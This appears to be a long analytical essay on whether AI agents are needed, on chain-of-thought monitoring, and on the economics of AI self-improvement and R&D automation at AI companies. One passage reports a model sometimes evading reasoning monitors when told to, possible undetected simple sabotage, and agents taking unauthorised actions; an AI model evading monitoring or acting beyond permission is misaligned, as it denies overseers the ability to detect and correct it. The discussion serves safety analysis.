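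The true share for agents is probably higher, because other companies run agents on Claude and pay Anthropic for each use. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay this way (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*), though some of them will be running chatbots. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes the company's growth to customers using more agents for more steps. By contrast, employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Claude at work for something other than coding (Rijo 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

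Anthropic is a heavy user of agents. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that since April 2026 the company has used more Claude each month, valued at customer prices, than it has spent on staff, excluding pay in shares. Those prices are higher than Anthropic's own costs, so the comparison overstates what the company gives up. Even so, Anthropic is choosing to use a large amount of computing power that it could sell.

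### What systems that only answer can do

Some very valuable AI systems don't act. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict its three-dimensional shape, which can take biologists months or years to determine in a laboratory. DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

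AlphaFold would have gained little from being an agent. Each prediction is useful by itself, and a biologist who takes a day to study one doesn't hold up the next. The system could also learn from existing data, because experimenters had already spent decades working out the roughly 170,000 protein structures that DeepMind used for training. Other scientific problems may suit non-agentic models equally well if people have collected enough data and can test the answers.

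The evidence from question answering is harder to interpret. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and mathematicians can use a correct answer without letting the model do anything else. But Astra's training included reinforcement learning, so the score doesn't show that a model trained only to predict could do as well. Selling Astra purely as a question-answering service would take away its tools, but it wouldn't remove any goals the model had picked up in training.

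For most work, a person has to check a non-agentic model's answer before using it, which limits how much time the model can save. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to draft a contract and one hour to check a draft. If 20% of the model's drafts are unusable and the lawyer has to write those contracts from scratch, the average contract takes 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 hours, so the lawyer completes about 2.2 times as many. Even a perfect model that drafted instantly could raise this only to four times as many if the lawyer still checked every draft. If checking took more than 80% as long as drafting, the imperfect model would save no time.

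People also check a system's recommendations less reliably as they come to trust it. Gwern compares this to drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking. A non-agentic model whose users do whatever it recommends is only slightly safer than an agent.

### Agents with readable plans

If people are going to build agents anyway, some designs may be safer than others. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend designs in which a program stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, and a language model uses them to decide what to do next.

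One advantage is that people can give such an agent a goal by writing it down. The manufacturer of the robot vacuum cleaner could tell it to clean the floor, without finding a measurable reward that stands in for a clean floor. The agent would have learned from human writing that emptying its dust bin onto the carpet doesn't count as cleaning. People could also read its plans before it carried them out.

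This argument works well for the simple loop that repaired the calendar, but less well once developers add reinforcement learning on task success, because the training may produce tendencies that don't appear in any of the stored sentences. Only text passes from one step of the loop to the next, so a long plan usually has to appear in it somewhere, but the model also does some work inside each step that nobody can read.

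Developers now depend on similar readability when they monitor a model's chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade this monitoring when told to, but OpenAI found no evidence that it hides its reasoning in innocent-looking text. OpenAI infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a model could carry out simple sabotage without writing anything revealing, but would have to write out the steps of anything complicated.

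OpenAI still uses the chain of thought, and it monitors every case where outside customers let Astra use tools. It also says its findings show the importance of auditing methods that don't rely on the chain of thought. So written reasoning is still useful evidence about complicated plans, but the absence of anything alarming in it doesn't show that an agent is safe.

Written reasoning may become less informative as model designs change. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers several times before producing each token. This lets the model do more computation between one word and the next. Several experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people couldn't follow the models' reasoning at all.

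Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Pachocki would have reason to agree, since, as Gizmodo points out, he co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". But the looped design is reportedly more efficient, so a company that kept its models readable might fall behind, as might one that insisted on human approval.

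Even LawZero, which Bengio founded to build a non-agentic AI, says it is researching agentic extensions of its predictor, though its safety case doesn't yet cover them. LawZero may think prediction alone won't be useful enough, or it may want a safer agent to be available because other companies will sell agents anyway.

### What would make the condition hold

Present systems don't meet the condition. Models that only answer questions are useful enough for some scientific problems and much everyday work, but customers pay billions of dollars for agents that write software. Companies have kept selling agents even though OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported agents taking unauthorised actions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI. A company with that belief is unlikely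 to give up agents on its own.

Society might gain from giving up AI agents. On Jones's figures, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about $23 trillion to people now living in the United States. Spread over ten years, that is $2.3 trillion a year, or roughly 8% of US GDP. A limit on agents that lowered the risk that much would be worthwhile if it cost less than this. The cost would be the difference between what agents produce and what the best non-agentic systems could produce in their place. That is probably far below 8% of GDP now, but it could grow large if agents came to do a big share of all work. However, a company that gave up its agents would lose all the profit from them and gain only a tiny part of the added safety.

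The condition could therefore be met if the performance gap became small, if governments enforced a limit on agents, or if both happened in part. Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million by breaking a ban on agents, and would pay $200 million if caught. The ban deters the company only if the chance of being caught is above 25%. If better non-agentic models reduced the extra profit to $10 million, the chance would only need to be above 5%. Research that makes non-agentic models more useful would thus make a ban easier to enforce, and a funder could support it for that reason.

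A ban on the loop would be very hard to enforce. Anyone with access to a capable language model can write one in an afternoon, and nobody can cut off access to a model once its developer has published it. Training on long tasks would be easier to restrict, because it takes far more computing power and fewer organisations can do it. Governments could restrict this training and still allow simpler agents, whose goals are more likely to stay in text that people can read. But those agents would become more capable as prediction improved, so a limit strict enough one year might be too loose the next.

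## What determines how fast AI can improve itself

If companies keep building agents, some of those agents will do AI research, and the more this speeds up progress, the less time people will have to notice and correct mistakes. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that this would start a cycle of self-improvement, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

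Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion may not follow even if such a machine exists. Each machine would be better at research than the last but would face a harder problem, because earlier machines would already have found the easiest improvements. Research may also need things that intelligence can't replace, such as computing power for experiments.

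In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how fast AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI might rewrite its own program and become far more capable than the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that progress normally comes from many small innovations, which firms copy and sell to one another, so the whole economy would probably speed up together. Neither could measure how much one improvement contributes to the next. Economists have since tried to measure this with an equation they already used to study economic growth.

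### The growth equation

Charles Jones, whose spending model an earlier section described, proposed the equation in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β).

A is software efficiency, so doubling it halves the computing power a company needs to get the same result. R is research effort and c is a constant. λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once. It is below 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same research effort produces half the percentage improvement it did before.

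Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = c′ · A^(λ−β).

This rate rises as software improves only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Here r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort raises efficiency enough to more than double research effort again.

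For example, let β be 1 and let the first doubling of efficiency take six months:

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 24 months |

With λ at 1.2, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 46 months. That can't happen, so the equation must stop being accurate before then, for instance because software approaches some limit.

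Two fields with the same r can accelerate at different rates. Most economists assume that λ is at most 1, in which case an r of 1.2 might come from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5. Each doubling would then take 0.93 times as long as the last, a much gentler acceleration than in the table.

Progress can still be fast if r is below 1. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every six months, and AI researchers suddenly increase research effort tenfold. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, progress immediately becomes 6.3 times as fast and then gradually slows. The next 13 doublings take about 32 months instead of 78. So a company could make years of progress in a short time, although the acceleration wouldn't sustain itself.

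The equation also covers only software. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the software loop from two others, one in which AI helps design better chips and one in which it helps produce more of them. Those loops could speed up progress even if r is below 1, but building factories takes longer than changing a program.

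### When experiments hold up the research

AI researchers on fixed chips could multiply quickly, but the computing power for their experiments would not. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent this problem with a production function, a formula for how much research comes from a given combination of inputs:

R = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

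K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, the formula simplifies to R = 2/(1/K + 1/L). If K stays at 1, R can never exceed 2, however large L becomes.

The table shows how much research effort increases when only labour grows, starting from K = L = 1:

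| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | unlimited | unlimited |

If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when the inputs have equal weight. If σ is below 1, growth keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

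The estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing power can replace researchers, is based on how companies responded to prices. If the two are easy to substitute, companies should buy much more computing power per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

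The first version of the analysis gives σ = 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing power. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more labour is useless without more experiments. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper, while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment close to their size became more expensive.

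The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different later estimate, that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, since the analysis depends on proportional changes. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong, especially the second, because it treats the number of large experiments as nearly constant.

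Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think researchers could overcome the compute bottleneck. Better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs in the past, so AI researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. Better algorithms also shorten the months it takes to train a new model. A company whose software becomes twice as efficient can train an equally capable model in half the time.

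This reply works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if the experiments have to grow along with the largest models. In that case, better algorithms would let a company train more capable models on the same chips, but it couldn't run more experiments than before.

### Estimates of the returns to research

When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, for example, r is 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that this simple calculation can be badly wrong.

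Researchers estimated r for Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests an r of 2.4, but fitting the growth equation to 255 measurements of the program's strength gave 0.83. The division is reliable only after a field has settled into steady growth, and Stockfish evidently hadn't.

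Erdil and colleagues also studied four other kinds of software, for which they had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing on the subject. One of the four was SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. The researchers started with a very wide range of possible values and used these data to narrow it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate with earlier ones, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. He bases his mainly on the falling cost of running a model at a given level of performance, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, base their estimate on computer vision.

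| Source | Kind of software | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | none | 1–4 |
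| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The estimates may also share an error, because many count only people as research effort, although companies' computing power for experiments has grown too. If that computing power contributed to past improvement, researchers achieved less on their own than these figures suggest. Tadepalli uses staff growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that all research inputs together have tripled each year, and using their figure would lower Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to 0.84.

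Past progress may also have depended on ever larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest models. Only about 2.6-fold of the nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that save little compute on small models but a lot on large ones. If AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could make only scale-independent improvements, r would be about 0.1, and the software loop would quickly slow to a halt.

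Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation. Companies knew they would have more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. Researchers who expected no new chips would look for different methods and might find them. We can't tell from past data how many such methods exist, because hardly anyone had a reason to search for them.

### How large an acceleration the models predict

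Even if r starts above 1, the acceleration must eventually end. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far it might go by running a simulation many times with different values for three quantities: r, the initial boost from automating AI research, and how far present software is from the best possible. They estimate about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

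These percentages are judgements more than measurements, especially where they depend on the limits of software. To estimate those limits, the researchers asked various people how software might become more efficient than the human brain, and by how much. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers agreed that the limits are much more uncertain than the simulation assumes, and that very large accelerations should therefore get more probability. A wider range should also make very small accelerations more probable.

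Davidson and Houlden start from the point where AI can do all AI research. Tadepalli considers the period when people still do some of the tasks, and finds that sustained acceleration then requires two things. The compute needed to run AI has to fall quickly enough, or companies will have to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. AI also has to take over new tasks quickly enough, or the tasks left to people will slow down the rest. Each requirement has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1.

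He estimates 1.07 for the first requirement, as shown in the table. For the second, he uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. He estimates that each time this length doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the research work still left to people. This gives returns of 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), so the falling cost of running AI is more likely to be the limiting factor.

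Tadepalli then drew random values for his inputs 200,000 times, and both requirements held in 49% of the draws. He says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, 49% is too high.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a more capable model must speed up research for the loop to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If r is 1, a 15% increase in research effort raises software efficiency by about 15%, which adds roughly one point to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself only if that additional point raises research effort by at least another 15%.

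So far the effect seems to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. If Claude added almost nothing to their productivity at the start of that period, each point raised it by about 9%. To reach the threshold, engineers would have had to become about twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high, but that the effect of each point is growing.

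Their conclusion is sensitive to r, which they set at 1 by assuming that software efficiency triples every year. They also cite an estimate that it rises tenfold, which would make r 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. But if engineers are only twice as productive, each point added just 4%, which is below the threshold on either estimate.

### Thorstad's objections

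In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly against the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom have defended this view. Thorstad considers it an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to think growth in AI's intelligence would slow before reaching that level.

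One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but acceleration depends on whether λ is larger than β. Over roughly four decades, research effort doubled about four times while chip density doubled about 20 times. Dividing 20 by four gives an r of about 5. This is compatible with rapid self-improvement, although the estimate uses the same shortcut that went wrong for chess.

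Thorstad also argues that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part. This is his strongest objection because, if σ is below 1, it holds for any value of r. Eth and Davidson's reply about experiments that use less compute might answer it, depending on how large the experiments have to be.

Another of his reasons is that engineers can't keep shrinking transistors forever and larger computers need more energy and money. These physical limits matter a great deal for the two chip loops but less for the software loop, which by definition uses the chips a company already has. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how close they are.

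Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly steady improvements in performance. But this comparison depends on the scale used to measure performance, as Hubinger's claim about exponential growth did. Cunningham and colleagues could replace the Epoch index with its exponential without changing their result, because the result depends on how much research the more capable system does. Thorstad's argument would be convincing if a steady rise in test scores brought only a steady rise in research output, but we can't tell from scores alone whether it does.

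These replies make a sustained acceleration plausible, but they don't show that it would continue until AI was vastly more intelligent than people. Thorstad's scepticism is most persuasive about that stronger claim, which requires r to stay above 1 through very many doublings. Much less acceleration would still leave people with little time to correct mistakes. Three years of progress in one year would be enough, and the one-off jump that can happen even when r is below 1 might be too.

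### Which parameters decide the answer

Researchers have their best estimates for the parameters that matter least. Cunningham and colleagues consider the link between computing power and capability the best-measured part of the self-improvement loop, because scores on the Epoch index have risen by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training computing power. Researchers also have reasonable estimates of how fast companies have hired staff. But in Tadepalli's simulation, learning the exact growth rate of the tasks AI can complete would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates.

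Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for learning all his other inputs together. The four estimates of this rate that he combines differ by more than a factor of ten, and the lowest is Gundlach and colleagues' figure for improvements that don't depend on scale. Since r is this rate divided by the growth of research effort, better measurements could move the estimate of r well above or well below 1.

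But knowing r exactly wouldn't be enough to predict a sustained software-driven acceleration, because a σ below 1 would prevent one at any plausible r. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 15% threshold with how much research effort rises when models become more capable, but they have almost no evidence about the size of that rise.

AI companies could find out much more about σ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Using AI labour instead of human labour could make this cheaper. A company could also ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If they expected little from doubling researchers alone but a lot from doubling both, that would be evidence that experiments are the bottleneck.

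## How fast AI research is being automated

Nearly all the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own staff and models. Outsiders can't check most of these figures, and each company chose what to count.

### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

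In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because the company would never have spent that long on them.

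In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's own 2026 survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

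Writing code faster can shift the delay to other steps. Anthropic reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become a new bottleneck.

### Faster training code

Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise. The model receives a program that trains a small AI system and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

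This is strong evidence that Claude has become better than people at one kind of research, where someone else sets the goal and a computer can score every attempt. It is much weaker evidence of how fast Anthropic can train a real model. As Anthropic points out, the size of the speed-up depends on how much the original program could be improved.

Cunningham and colleagues explain why large gains on one component can have a small effect overall. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one step 52 times as efficient and can't improve the other, training as a whole becomes only 1.96 times as efficient. Some components also have a natural limit. For example, code that already reaches half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

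AI agents have done worse where people had already found the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR started six AI models from a record set in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on computing power and other running costs. The models made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people need about 16 hours of work, costing $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 spent on people would buy about 4%.

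Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging fruit. On this view, a new model may bring many improvements soon after its release, then very few until a more capable model arrives.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement), developed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. It reached at least level 3, collaboration, on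 more than 90%, and didn't reach level 5 on anything Anthropic measured.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic assessed Claude's role in its AI R&D by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorting them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk.

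The rise from 1% to 26% is probably real, but it may make the change look more sudden than it was. If Claude was already doing most of the work in many categories, a modest improvement could have moved them all from "collaborates" to "leads" within a few months.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

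OpenAI's staff use agents heavily. By mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using over $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. However, running time is a poor measure of what agents achieve, since an agent can spend hours on something that fails.

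Over the six months to July, the agents still needed a person to step in at least once in more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI also warns that the overall pace of research probably won't grow as fast as its figures for code and experiments. Its researchers are each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but they also have much more computing power than they did then.

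Outside observers disagree about the trend. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But in OpenAI's analysis of its researchers' sessions, success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. An AI system graded those sessions, and OpenAI excluded those with unclear outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the AI, so the mix of tasks within each level may have changed.

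### Judgement about what to try

Both companies say that people choose the problems and AI does more and more of the rest. Anthropic has tested whether Claude can take over some of the choosing. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. The best Claude model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

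That test favours Claude, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong at one moment in five, Claude would have the better idea about 29% of the time overall. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion, provided the researcher can tell which of its suggestions are better than their own.

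Anthropic has also tried its agents on a whole research project. It gave them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size commercial models. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the project didn't test whether agents can decide what is worth studying. Anthropic says Claude still falls well short when it has to choose goals.

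### Why a high share can mean a small speed-up

Amdahl's law, which an earlier section used to compare agents with tools, also limits how much automation can speed up research. If AI does 80% of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, a project that took ten months still takes two. The pace rises at most fivefold. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the speed-up is

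1/((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI does it instantly | Speed-up if AI does it ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

Writing code is only part of research. People also have to decide what to build, wait for experiments and interpret the results, so the 80% figure for code written by Claude can't simply go into the first column.

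Anthropic's index covers more of the process, so it is a better guide to what to expect. Suppose, with made-up speeds, that the 26% of work Claude leads goes ten times as fast, the 64% it collaborates on goes one and a half times as fast, and the other 10% is unchanged. If these are shares of working time, the same work would take 55% as long, making researchers about 1.8 times as productive. But research also uses computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments contribute equally, and the number of experiments stays the same, software would improve only about a third faster.

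This is consistent with Anthropic's late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. That finding does not rule out a smaller acceleration. The pace of progress is a better measure than lines of code of whether self-improvement is slow, because it is a result of research rather than an input.

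The table also shows that the limit on the speedup rises faster as more of the work is automated. Going from 50% to 60% raises the limit from 2 times to 2.5, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from 5 times to 10. A company could therefore see modest effects for years and then a large one, if AI began to do the tasks that now limit the pace of research.

### Fast progress without a feedback loop

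AI is improving quickly, but that alone doesn't show that it is improving itself. Companies have also been buying much more computing power every year, which would produce better models even if people still did all the research.

Cunningham and colleagues give figures from which we can work out how much progress to expect without any feedback. A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when its effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, grows by a factor of 2.72. Computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and software efficiency perhaps threefold. Taking 4.5 for the first, the index should rise each year by

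6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) ≈ 17 points.

About 10 of these points come from computing power and 7 from software. In Epoch's data, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so we don't need a feedback loop to explain the recent pace. If AI had doubled the speed of software progress, we would expect about 24 points a year. An increase of a third, as in the example above, would add only 2 or 3 points, which would be hard to detect.

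This is fairly good evidence that there was no large acceleration up to the summer of 2026. It can't rule out one that has just begun, because an idea takes months to reach a released model. Figures for training compute since 2024 are also poor.

Anthropic says the length of the tasks that AI can complete now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. Its own examples suggest that this change was caused by something other than AI speeding up AI research. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take 12 hours. Task length doubled about four and a half times in the first year, when Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code, and three times in the second, when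 it came to write much of it. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but the faster trend evidently began before AI was doing much of the research.

Growth that depends on buying more chips can also stop. In the formula above, progress falls from 17 to 7 points a year if training compute stops growing, and perhaps further if new algorithms work well only at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

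Restricting one model has less effect, because a company can use the same chips to work on others. In August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59% in a week, but OpenAI reports that increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

A feedback loop exists as soon as AI helps at all with AI research. A self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues use the term, requires much more. Progress would have to keep getting faster even if companies stopped adding people and computing power. They estimate that for this to happen, each additional point on Epoch's index would have to raise research effort by about 15%, and that engineers have become about 9% more productive per point (see the previous section).

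The 9% applies to engineers and the 15% to research as a whole, so the gap is probably wider than it looks. If labour and experiments each account for half of research effort, a 9% gain for engineers raises total effort by only about 4%. If the lowest answer in METR's survey, 1.4 times, is correct, engineers themselves gained only about 2% per point.

However, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points may have had larger effects. If engineers went from twice to four times as productive over the last four points, each of those points made them about 19% more productive and raised total research effort by about 9%. That increase in research effort is still below 15%, but it is above the 7% that would be enough if software efficiency is rising tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

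The threshold may have moved too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests research effort is now growing faster than the threefold a year assumed in the 15% figure. If effort were growing fivefold a year while efficiency still tripled, the returns to research would be lower and the threshold would rise to about 23%. This estimate is rough because the growth equation is least reliable during such rapid change.

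Two researchers who co-wrote the paper call its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They say the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So the loop doesn't sustain itself at present, according to the best available calculation, but the calculation gives little idea of how many more generations of models it would take for the loop to do so.

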